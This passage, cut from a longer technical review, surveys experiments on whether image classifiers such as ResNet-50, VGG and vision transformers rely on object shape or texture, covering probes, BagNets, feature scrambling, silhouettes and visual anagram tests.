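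In ResNet-50, the estimated share of dimensions encoding shape rose from 12.5% in the first of five stages to 17.0% in the last, while the share encoding texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. The estimate uses one dimension per channel rather than one per position, so it probably misses shape information carried only by where a channel is active. That would hide most of the shape information in early layers, where each unit covers too little of the image to respond to a silhouette.

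### Drawing the outline from a layer's activations

Islam and colleagues also tested for shape using a method that preserves spatial positions. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a small readout of one or three convolutional layers to label each pixel in a photograph. One version of the task used only two labels, object and background, and the other used object classes such as "horse". The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

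| Source of the activations (one-layer readout) | Outline | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, last stage | 48.0 | 6.1 |
| Trained, stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Trained, stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Trained, stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Trained, stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Trained, stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

The readout traced outlines as well from stage 4 as from stage 5, but it identified the class of each pixel much better from stage 5. Islam and colleagues are surprised by how much shape information the first three stages hold. The first stage's result is less impressive because the same stage of an untrained network, with random weights, gave a slightly better outline. But combining stages 2 to 5 raised the outline score to 77.3, so the earlier stages hold some information about outlines that the last one lacks.

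A readout can produce a good outline even if no unit in the layer responds to the whole outline. If the layer distinguishes fur from grass at each position, the readout can mark the positions with fur, which together form the silhouette of a dog. The network's low scores on photographs with altered textures, 45.7 for outlines and 8.5 for classes, suggest that something like this happens, although part of the drop may be because the readout wasn't trained on such photographs.

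Most of this information appears early in training. After ten of the ninety passes through ImageNet, the outline score had reached 97% of its final value and the class score 88%. The 97% overstates how much the first ten passes added, because an untrained ResNet-50 with a three-layer readout already has an outline score of 58.0. About nine tenths of the improvement over that score had happened by the tenth pass. The neuron shares for texture and shape changed over a longer period. Texture dominated at the start, and shape's share kept growing at texture's expense in the network's last stage but hardly grew in stage 4.

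Islam and colleagues then ran an experiment that bears directly on whether the same neurons represent both shape and texture. They ranked the 2,048 neurons of the last stage by how closely each followed shape, texture or neither, set the top 300 in one ranking to zero, and ran the existing readout again.

| Neurons set to zero | Outline | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 |
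| 300 most specific to shape | 61.6 | 38.0 |
| 300 most specific to texture | 66.3 | 37.6 |
| 300 most specific to other factors | 62.9 | 40.0 |

Losing the shape neurons damaged the outlines only slightly more than losing the texture neurons or those ranked for other factors. The difference should have been far larger if separate groups of neurons represented shape and texture. Losing the texture neurons hurt the class score slightly more than losing the shape neurons did. A readout trained only on the most texture-specific neurons also outlined and labelled objects better than one trained only on the most shape-specific neurons. These results count against a clean separation of shape and texture neurons in the last stage. They are weaker evidence that the same neurons represent both, because a neuron may appear in more than one ranking and neither task required the readout to recognise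 a texture.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches

Line drawings separate shape from surface without adding a misleading texture. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, tested VGG-16 on 42 objects in three forms: photographs without their backgrounds, line drawings of the photographed objects, and rough sketches with simplified, somewhat distorted shapes. People named nearly all of them, while VGG-16 did well on the photographs and poorly on the drawings and sketches.

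To find where in the network the processing of drawings goes wrong, Singer and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels. For a given layer and kind of picture, they computed the difference between the activation patterns for each of the 861 possible pairs of objects. They then correlated the 861 differences for photographs with the 861 for drawings. The correlation is high if objects with similar activation patterns in photographs also have similar patterns in drawings, even when a photograph and a drawing of the same object cause quite different activations.

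The representations of photographs and drawings had a similar structure in the middle layers, but the similarity dropped sharply after the fourth pooling layer. Photographs and sketches showed the same pattern more weakly. The representations of drawings and sketches became steadily more alike up to the layer before the output. Late layers thus seem to group pictures by whether they have natural surfaces, which drawings and sketches both lack.

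This fits the probe results, which also showed that shape becomes harder to read out in the last layers. To check whether the middle layers contain enough information to recognise a drawing, Singer and colleagues froze VGG-16 up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the later layers on about fifty drawings per ImageNet class. The network then recognised the drawings about as well as the photographs, but it remained poor on the sketches. Evidently, the frozen features were good enough for drawings that keep an object's true contours, but the original later layers did not use them.

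The contours of a drawing lie where the edges of the photographed object lie, so part of the agreement in the middle layers may come from edges in matching places. It also doesn't show whether VGG-16 represents small pieces of contour or the whole form. Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, addressed the second problem with the same kind of analysis on 685 photographs. They compared each layer's responses to the photographs with its responses to three kinds of silhouette:

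- plain black silhouettes
- silhouettes whose lower half they had flipped left to right, which changes the overall form but few of the local contours
- silhouettes with ragged edges, which keep the overall form but spoil the local contours

In most layers of VGG-19, no kind of silhouette resembled the photographs above chance. The plain and flipped silhouettes did in the last fully connected layers, but the ragged ones did not, which suggests that VGG-19 depends on local contours. The middle layers that represented photographs and drawings so similarly may therefore have been responding largely to lines inside the object, which a silhouette lacks. The backgrounds in Jarvers and Neumann's photographs are another difference.

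In ResNet-50, plain, flipped and ragged silhouettes were all above chance after the third block, but the plain and flipped ones fell back to chance in the fourth. Jarvers and Neumann take the success of ragged silhouettes as a sign of weak sensitivity to global shape. But flipping the lower half made no systematic difference, so ResNet-50 may instead use local contours larger than the five-pixel-wide ragged edge. They also warn against overinterpreting results from layers that average over positions. Averaging makes two pictures with the same feature in different places look alike, so similarity can rise even though the layer has lost information about how features are arranged.

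### A measure of complexity

If a probe can read a property from an early layer, the network needs little computation to extract it. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, turned this idea into a number. They first decomposed the last layer before the classifier of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 into 10,000 features. As with a sparse autoencoder, each feature is a direction in the layer's activations. For each feature, they then followed three steps:

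1. Record the feature's value *z* for 20,000 photographs.
2. At successive depths of the network, fit a linear probe that predicts *z* from the activations there. The probe's quality is *R*², the fraction of the variation in *z* that it predicts.
3. Multiply each *R*² by the variance of *z*, average over the *n* depths, and subtract the result from 1.

*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σₗ Var(*z*) *R*²ₗ

The variance is usually about 1, so the complexity *K* is about 1 minus the average *R*² across depths. Suppose that probes at five depths predict a blue-sky feature with *R*² of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. The average is 0.92, so *K* is 0.08. If the values for a dog's ear are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.32 and *K* is 0.68. *K* is near 0 when a feature is available almost from the start and near 1 when it is available only at the end.

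Fel and colleagues count only information that a linear probe can extract, a version of what information theorists call V-information. Ordinary mutual information would not work here because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. Encrypting an image preserves all its information, so the mutual information between the image and "contains an ear" stays the same, although finding the ear becomes far harder. The measure assumes that each layer encodes a feature in the form most convenient for a linear probe. If a layer stores a partly computed feature in some other form, *K* will overestimate the feature's complexity.

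To see what simple and complex features look like, Fel and colleagues sorted the 10,000 features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them.

| Complexity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | low image quality, parts of people, trademarks |
| High | ears, curves, insect legs, whiskers |

The simple end consists mostly of colours and plain patterns, and the complex end of structured parts and shapes. The complex end includes curves, even though InceptionV1 has curve detectors about a third of the way through. This may be because these features come from ResNet-50's last layer, where a feature that looks like a curve may depend on much more than a short arc. The descriptions are also based on images generated to activate each cluster, which can be misleading.

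The study doesn't settle whether textures are simpler than shapes when both are large. It includes large, simple features, such as sky, and fairly small, complex ones, such as whiskers, but it doesn't compare a giraffe's coat with a teapot of the same size. The measure also can't fully separate complexity from size, because both tend to rise with depth. A probe can detect a large blue area in an early layer by adding up blue values over many positions. For a giraffe's coat, such a sum would reveal the colours and the amount of border but not the form of whole patches, so part of the pattern might become readable only once a unit's field covers a patch. The coat could then get a high *K* even if a single stage with large filters could describe it, as results with random filters from Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggest.

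### Where complex features arise and how much they matter

ResNet-50's skip connections add each block's input to whatever the block's convolutions compute from it:

*f*ₗ₊₁(*x*) = *f*ₗ(*x*) + *g*ₗ(*f*ₗ(*x*))

Fel and colleagues compared both parts of this sum with the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features. For simple features, the skip connection carried nearly all the information after the third block, so later blocks passed them along almost unchanged. Complex features built up gradually through both parts. Early layers can therefore produce a simple feature that is still present in the last layer, so its presence there is a poor guide to how much processing it needed.

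Complex features also tended to become available later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between complexity and time of appearance. This is compatible with Islam and colleagues' experiment, in which outlines appeared early, because separating an object from its background is a cruder task than detecting whiskers.

A probe can't measure how much a feature contributes to the label, but that contribution is easy to calculate here because the last step is linear. Each feature adds its value times a fixed weight to a class's score, and Fel and colleagues define the feature's importance as the average size of that contribution. After the first pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, simpler features were generally more important. The most important features had also become simpler over time, in that probes could find them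 in earlier layers.

Part of this may reflect how often features occur. A feature active in many photographs has a higher average contribution than a rare one with the same weight, and grass appears in more photographs than insect legs do. Complex features were also less redundant. When Fel and colleagues hid some of the layer's channels, they lost more information about complex features than about simple ones. If shapes depend on fewer channels, counts like those of Islam and colleagues will give shape a small share even where the network represents it well.

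The network's performance also depends on the complex features, even though each has low importance. Performance fell noticeably when Fel and colleagues progressively removed these features, starting with the most complex. They call them "support features", a large group whose members each contribute little but together contribute substantially. ResNet-50's performance may therefore depend only slightly on any one ear or whisker feature but more heavily on the whole group, for example when distinguishing animals whose fur looks the same.

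## Experiments that limit how far a network sees or scramble the arrangement of parts

A whisker fits inside a small patch of a photograph, but the arrangement of a cat's head, legs and tail does not. A network that recognises cats from small patches alone can't be using that arrangement. Researchers have therefore built networks with small receptive fields and measured how much accuracy they lose. Others keep the receptive field large and rearrange the parts of the image. A small receptive field rules out large-scale textures as well as global shapes, whereas rearranging the parts destroys a shape but leaves a texture mostly intact.

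### Classifying photographs from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) made their small-field networks by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. This reduced the receptive field in the last convolutional layer from 483 pixels to 9, 17 or 33, depending on which 3×3 filters they kept.

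They named these networks BagNets after bag-of-features models, a leading approach to image recognition before deep learning. Those models counted how often each of a set of local patterns occurred in an image and ignored where. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch of the image. Its score for class *k* is

scoreₖ = (1/*n*) Σₚ *w*ₖ · *f*(*x*ₚ)

where *f*(*x*ₚ) is the list of features for patch *p*, *w*ₖ is the list of weights for the class, and *n* is the number of patches. Suppose that four patches contribute 8, 4, 0 and 0 points of evidence for "teapot", because one contains the spout and another the handle. The score is 3, and it remains 3 if the spout and handle change places. A BagNet doesn't even take account of which parts occur together. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

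Since ResNet-50 ends in the same way, the important difference is how much of the image each *f*(*x*ₚ) can describe.

A BagNet with patches 17 pixels wide ranked the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure rose to 87.6%, close to the 88.6% that Gatys and colleagues reported for the full VGG-19. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that BagNets' first choice is correct for 41.4% of images with 9-pixel patches, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 61.3% with 33-pixel patches. The 41.4% is high for a choice among 1,000 classes, since a 9-pixel patch covers less than 0.2% of the image.

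High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises global shapes. Gatys and colleagues' Gram-matrix classifier might have succeeded because of units that respond to whole objects, but the largest BagNet did nearly as well without any units that can do this. VGG-19 could reach its accuracy without using large arrangements of parts, although it may use them anyway.

A small patch can contain a local shape, so BagNets don't show that texture alone is enough to classify images. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. For flamingos, these patches showed beaks. For book jackets they showed lettering, and for grooms, the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up.

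It is also hard to tell why BagNets are less accurate than networks with larger receptive fields. A 33-pixel field is too small to contain either a whole patch of a giraffe's coat in close-up or the outline of a teapot, so the better accuracy with a larger field could come from large-scale textures, global shapes or both.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary networks work like BagNets. They found that the class scores of BagNets correlate with those of VGG-16, with *r* rising from 0.70 for 9-pixel patches to 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because two networks can produce similar scores in different ways.

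As a more direct test, they scrambled photographs with Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures are hard for people to recognise. But this test favours VGG-16, because the synthesis matches a VGG network's own Gram matrices and so largely preserves the activity that VGG uses to choose a label. An image made to match VGG's features may also contain patterns that only VGG can recognise, similar to the noise-like metamers of Feather and colleagues.

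Another test looks for interactions between distant parts of the image. In a BagNet, masking a bicycle's wheel might lower the bicycle score by 2 and masking the saddle might lower it by 1. Masking both must then lower it by 3, provided that no patch touches both. If *s*(*x*) is the score for image *x*, and each δᵢ is the change that masks one region, this means

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* + δᵢ)]

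A network that needs the wheel and the saddle in the right arrangement could lose 3 points when either is missing and also 3, rather than 6, when both are. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image, in squares separated by one square's width. They measured how well the drop from masking all the squares together correlated with the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper, more accurate networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 showed more of these long-range interactions.

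A network can add up evidence in this way and still use the positions of parts. For example, VGG-16's fully connected layers could add 2 points for a spout on the left and none for a spout on the right. The effects of masking would still add up exactly, but moving the spout would change the score. The test is therefore good evidence that VGG-16 combines distant parts in a simple way, but weaker evidence that it ignores their positions.

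BagNets and ordinary networks also depend on the same regions of a photograph. Brendel and Bethge masked the hundred 8×8 squares that contributed the most evidence in a BagNet, about an eighth of the image. When they used the 33-pixel BagNet to select the squares, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.19 in VGG-16, 0.29 in ResNet-50 and 0.39 in ResNet-152. For the two ResNets, this drop was larger than with any of four standard methods for selecting squares, even though those methods had access to the network being tested. But two networks can use the same region differently. For example, one might respond to the number of spouts and another to the spout's position.

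### Rearranging features inside the network

Cutting a photograph into squares and shuffling them moves its parts, but also slices through some of them and adds sharp edges where the squares meet. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided both problems by shuffling a network's features instead of its input.

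They began with five CNNs that differed mainly in filter size, with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels in the last convolutional layer. The input was 224 pixels wide, so only the largest field could cover the whole image. They trained each network separately on three collections of pictures:

- Sketchy, with 75,471 black-and-white drawings in 125 classes, which show contours but no surfaces
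- Animals, with 37,322 colour photographs in 50 classes
- ImageNet

Accuracy rose with field size and then levelled off, and it rose more for sketches than for animals. A network with larger filters also has more weights, so Farahat and colleagues widened the 11-pixel network until it had as many weights as the 227-pixel one. The widened network improved only slightly, and on sketches it still did worse than an ordinary network with a 15-pixel field.

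A larger receptive field could help simply by collecting more evidence, even if the network ignores how the parts are arranged. To test this, Farahat and colleagues froze each trained network, removed its final averaging and classifier, and passed its last feature maps to a second network. One version of this second network received the features in their original positions. It had four residual units, each with a 3×3 filter, and could combine features from the entire image before its own final averaging. Another version had only 1×1 filters, so it added computation without combining positions. The third had 3×3 filters but received the features in a random arrangement that was the same for every image.

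A fully connected layer could learn to reverse a fixed rearrangement. The second network can't easily do so, because its small filters use the same weights at every position, while the neighboring features they combine come from different parts of the image at each position.

| Second network | Gain on sketches | Gain on animals and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 filters, features in place | large when the first network had a small field | small |
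| 1×1 filters, features in place | slight | slight |
| 3×3 filters, features rearranged | smaller, and only with 11- and 23-pixel fields | none beyond the first network |

For sketches, the 1×1 version shows that extra depth is not the main reason for the gain, and the rearranged version shows that better pooling of evidence explains little of it. Most of the rest must come from the arrangement of features. A CNN can therefore learn to use the relative positions of distant features when doing so helps with the task. The small gain that remained after rearrangement may come from which features occur together, since a drawing with both a wheel and a saddle is probably a bicycle wherever they are.

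Farahat and colleagues also took the networks trained with features in their original positions and rearranged the features only at test time. Accuracy dropped sharply for sketches, much less for animals and by an intermediate amount for ImageNet. The drop was largest when the first network had a small receptive field. Exchanging features only between neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so the unfamiliarity of rearranged input, which may make any network fail, can't explain most of the drop.

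Those networks could still contain shapes despite the weak effect on animals, because rearrangement changes only the relations between features and leaves the form inside each feature's field intact. If a 95-pixel field contains an animal's face, moving the feature leaves the face in one piece. Rearrangement also matters less as the first network's field grows, because more of the useful arrangement is then inside each feature.

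### Zebras and water towers

ImageNet's overall result is intermediate, but its classes differ greatly. Farahat and colleagues gave each class a scrambling ratio, its F1 score after the rearrangement divided by its F1 score before. The F1 score is high only if the network finds most images of the class and rarely applies the label to anything else. A ratio near 1 means that arrangement hardly matters for that class. They included only classes with an F1 score above 0.75 before the rearrangement, since a score that is already low cannot fall much.

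For features with an 11-pixel field, the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on Animals. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the ImageNet classes affected least, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among those affected most. The same network can recognise one class almost regardless of how its parts are arranged but rely heavily on arrangement for another. A claim that averages over classes, such as "CNNs use texture", therefore depends on which classes are in the test.

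Mostly the same classes tolerated rearrangement at every field size. The classes that suffered most varied with field size, and their sensitivity was high only when the first network's field was small. A zebra's stripes are useful at every scale in the study, whereas the parts of a water tower have to be combined, either within a feature or in the second network. Farahat and colleagues warn that the division between tolerant and sensitive classes doesn't always match intuition about which classes have a characteristic shape. Some local shapes, such as a dog's nose, are informative by themselves, so a class can depend on shape and still tolerate rearrangement.

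The same differences appear in how networks group images. Farahat and colleagues compared the similarities between images in the 11-pixel network with those in the 227-pixel network. The two sets of similarities matched less well for the twenty most sensitive classes than for the twenty least sensitive. The small-field network grouped jacamars with bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which have similar colours and local features. Across the three collections, a small field approximated a large one least well on sketches. A small-field network like a BagNet may therefore be a good model of how an ordinary CNN recognises zebras but a poor model of how it recognises water towers.

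### How large an arrangement the networks learn

Even for sketches, increasing the first network's field beyond 47 pixels brought little improvement. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs learn arrangements only up to an intermediate size and do not capture an object's global shape. They describe the useful features as covering at most 4–5% of the image's area, which can sound smaller than it is. A 47-pixel square is a fifth as wide as the image, enough to contain a wheel or a head in many pictures.

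Their other evidence comes from finding the smallest piece of each image that a network still classifies correctly. The search has three steps:

1. Crop the image from each corner to 75% of its width and height, which gives four pieces.
2. Enlarge each piece to 224×224 pixels and classify it.
3. Repeat the procedure on every piece that still gets the correct label, and stop when none of its four crops does.

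After five rounds, a piece is 24% as wide as the original image. The network with the 227-pixel field could recognise a zebra from its face or a small area of stripes, while the network with the 11-pixel field needed a larger piece. Networks with smaller fields generally needed larger pieces, and the difference was largest for sketches. Adding the second network let the small-field networks recognise smaller pieces, but only if the features stayed in place.

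Networks that combine features over a larger area thus learn more distinctive features, and a single such feature can identify the object. But enlarging a 53-pixel-wide piece to fill the input puts small-field networks at a disadvantage, because an 11-pixel field then spans fewer than three of the original pixels. A network that can recognize a zebra from its face alone may also still use the rest of the zebra when it is visible.

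Farahat and colleagues' results on individual classes also suggest that the limit isn't strict. The 227-pixel network did significantly better than the 95-pixel network on the twenty most sensitive ImageNet classes, but not on the twenty least sensitive. Some classes therefore seem to benefit from structure more than 95 pixels wide, even if the average benefit is small.

They explain the intermediate size as a trade-off between how reliably a feature indicates a class and how often it appears in pictures of that class. A feature that responds only to an entire horse is reliable when it is active, but misses horses that are lying down, turned away or partly hidden. A short contour appears in nearly every picture of a horse, but also in most other pictures. A horse's head or leg is fairly common in pictures of horses and fairly rare elsewhere. If this is right, a CNN trained to classify images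 has little reason to learn global shapes, even when its receptive field is large enough.

### Silhouettes with their parts moved

Farahat and colleagues' strongest evidence that networks use the arrangement of parts comes from networks trained on sketches. Networks trained only on photographs behave differently on pictures that show no surfaces. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested ordinary ImageNet-trained VGG-19 and AlexNet networks on such pictures in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

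VGG-19 and AlexNet did not rank the correct label first for any of forty outline drawings. The correct label was in VGG-19's top five for two drawings and in AlexNet's for one, although people easily recognised all forty. VGG-19's top five included "envelope" for nineteen drawings, probably because an envelope is also mostly white with thin dark lines.

The networks did much better on forty black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for twenty and AlexNet for fifteen. When Baker and colleagues reduced the same forty objects to outlines, VGG-19 recognised only three, so the silhouettes did not simply show easier objects. VGG-19 also recognised fewer silhouettes when the colours changed, nine in red on white and seven in white on black, although the contours were identical. It evidently uses the contour, but how it does so depends on the surface inside.

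VGG-19's mistakes suggested that it was using short pieces of contour. One silhouette showed a bear with its outline simplified to mostly straight lines. People still see a bear, but VGG-19's top choices included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but don't otherwise resemble a bear. VGG-19 also recognised 13 of 20 man-made objects but only 7 of 20 animals. This fits the same explanation, because the curve of a hammer's claw identifies the tool better than a short piece of an animal's back identifies the species.

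Baker and colleagues tested the idea with six silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised. In one version they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours, and in the other they kept the overall form but gave it a sawtooth edge.

| Silhouettes | Correct label in VGG-19's top five | Named correctly by people after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% (24 other objects) |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
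| Jagged edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The sixth rearranged silhouette was a shirt, which VGG-19 labeled "sweatshirt". This pattern is hard to explain if VGG-19 depends mainly on global shape.

The experiment is too limited to support Baker and colleagues' conclusion that VGG-19 has no access to global shape at all. It used only six objects, and rearranging them left large pieces intact. VGG-19 also had five guesses from a fixed list, while people had to produce a name. On average, VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for intact silhouettes as for rearranged ones, so the arrangement may have made some difference.

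The jagged edges are a more serious problem because they add new detail to the outline as well as removing some. VGG-19 labelled several of the jagged silhouettes as poodles, curly-coated retrievers or other curly-haired dogs. It may have failed because the edge looked like fur, regardless of what it had registered about the overall shape. Jarvers and Neumann's comparison agrees with Baker and colleagues' result, since ragged silhouettes didn't resemble photographs in VGG-19's activations, but it used much the same kind of edge and so may have the same problem.

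VGG-19's failure with outlines lies in how it uses its features, which may themselves be adequate. Singer and colleagues got a closely related network to recognise line drawings by retraining only its later layers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network could contain latent shape information that is outweighed by other information.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Silhouettes and sketches lack surface detail, which makes them unusual input for a network trained on photographs. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that keeps the surface detail the same and changes only the arrangement. Each pair of images uses the same sixteen square pieces in a 4×4 grid, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other.

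They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At each step, the model makes two predictions of the noise to remove. It makes the first as if the picture showed a wolf. For the second, the program rearranges the picture's pieces, the model predicts the noise as if the result showed an elephant, and the program moves the pieces of that prediction back to their original places. Removing the noise from both predictions together steers the picture toward a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Every prompt asked for simple black paint on a grey background.

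The test has 72 pairs of images drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network's score is the percentage of pairs in which it labels both images correctly. Guessing at random gives 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignored arrangement would score zero, because it would give both images in a pair the same label and be right about one at most.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including CNNs, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. The best came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

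| Network | Kind | Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | CNN | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | CNN | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | CNN | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | transformer | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer | 77.78% | 56 |

New local patterns form where two pieces meet, and they differ between the arrangements, so a network might identify the animals from those joins alone. BagNets provide a check on this, because their patches cover the joins and such a shortcut should help them. They score close to chance, which rules out shortcuts up to 33 pixels wide. A network could still use larger local shapes, such as a head formed by a few neighbouring pieces, each 64 pixels wide. A high score therefore requires sensitivity to arrangement,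 but possibly only at the intermediate size that Farahat and colleagues describe.

ResNet-50 got twelve pairs right, well above the one expected by chance, so it does use arrangement to some extent. Its low score could also reflect the unfamiliar painting style. A network that recognised each picture independently with a probability of 41% would score about 17% on pairs, even if style caused all its errors. Doshi and colleagues answer that low-scoring networks can correctly classify single pictures from the test, which makes style an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. The number of pairs is less of a concern, because the 86 networks' scores on a set of 1,440 pairs correlated with their original scores at *r* = 0.99.

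### Similar accuracy, different use of arrangement

The two versions of ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.35% for the one trained on labels and 74.96% for SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. But SigLIP named both animals in more than three times as many pairs as the label-trained version did. As the BagNet results had already suggested, ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

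The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because SigLIP learned from different images, probably including many more paintings, and its answers came from comparing the picture with written category names instead of from an ImageNet classifier. The answering method can't be the whole explanation, because EVA-CLIP, a larger network trained with captions, also scored 77.78% with an ImageNet classifier. Doshi and colleagues mostly credit training that rewards agreement between parts and wholes. DINOv2 learns without labels by making its output for a small crop of an image match another network's output for a larger view. Similarly, a caption describes the whole scene even when a crop shows only part of it.

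Architecture also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a code for each absolute position in the image. Label-trained versions that instead encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored between 38.89% and 52.77%, compared with 23.61% for the standard version. Part of the gap between the standard version and SigLIP could therefore come from how easily a network can represent spatial relations, as well as from the training objective.

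Doshi and colleagues also examined three changes to training that make CNNs follow shape more often when shape and texture conflict: altering the textures of the training images, training on adversarial images, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. All three clearly raised shape bias (adjusted for accuracy) but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Evidently, a network can rely less on texture without relying more on how parts are arranged. It may instead depend on local contours, as VGG-19 seemed to do with silhouettes.

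Across all 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score correlate at *r* = 0.64, so they are far from interchangeable. The anagram score also predicts several other abilities better than shape bias does. It correlates at 0.81 with resistance to image noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and at 0.76 with relying on the object instead of the background, compared with 0.32. However, many of the networks are different sizes of the same few designs, and the highest scorers had unusually extensive training. Sensitivity to arrangement may therefore accompany these abilities without causing them.

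### Where the arrangement enters

In a transformer, researchers can directly block distant patches from exchanging information. Each block of layers updates a patch's features using a weighted mixture of features from other patches, a process called attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block at a time in DINOv2-B/14, which divides the image into a 16×16 grid of patches. They let patches exchange information either only with those within one or two steps or only with those farther away.

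Letting patches exchange information only with nearby patches lowered the anagram score, most of all in the middle blocks. Letting them do so only with distant patches made little or no difference. But the first restriction is much larger. If steps run only horizontally and vertically, a patch has at most thirteen patches within two steps, counting itself, so the first restriction blocks about 95% of the exchange and the second about 5%. The comparison with the standard ViT-B/16 is more informative. Restricting that model to nearby patches disturbed it less, as one would expect if it makes less use of distant relations.

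Blocking attention is impossible in a CNN, which has none, so Doshi and colleagues compared activations instead. They measured how similar a network's activations were for three kinds of image pair, with sixty pairs of each:

- the same pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal

In early layers of EVA-CLIP, images made of the same pieces had the most similar representations. Past the middle of the network, representations of images showing the same animal became more alike, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected similarity. In ResNet-50, images made of the same pieces had the most similar representations in every layer. Showing the same animal increased similarity only slightly, and only in the last layer.

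Most of ResNet-50's activity therefore seems to depend on the pieces rather than their arrangement, even in layers whose theoretical receptive fields cover the entire picture. This fits the idea that the same late features contribute to both large textures and objects, and tolerate a lot of rearrangement in both. A small group of units could still respond only to a particular arrangement, because fifty such units among 2,048 would hardly affect a similarity computed over the whole layer. A few of them would be enough to account for ResNet-50's twelve pairs.

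## Tests that set shape against texture or remove one of them

The cue-conflict experiment, the best-known test of what a classifier uses, presents images whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin, and records whether the classifier's label matches the shape or the texture. Critics of this test prefer to remove most of one kind of information from an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. The two approaches have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same ResNet-50 architecture. A third approach, the anagram test, varies only the arrangement of an image's parts.

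### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of sixteen everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no identifying surface, so their texture pictures showed many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because a network can't classify an image by a texture it doesn't recognise.

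Geirhos and colleagues combined the pictures by style transfer, which extends the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues. Style transfer adjusts an image until its Gram matrices match those of the texture picture, while keeping the activations at each position close to those of the object photograph. The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations, too many to show one person in a session, so the researchers made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. They analyzed only the 1,200 images in which the shape and texture categories conflict, leaving out the 80 in which they are the same.

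Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of sixteen icons. The instructions asked for the object they saw and mentioned neither shape nor texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues translated the 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same sixteen categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The score is

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

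where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that name the shape's category and *n*ₜ the number that name the texture's. Answers that name neither don't count. Hermann and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, 15.7% shape and 44.9% texture, give a shape bias of 15.7 / 60.6, or 26%. The other 39% of its answers have no effect on the score.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
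| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

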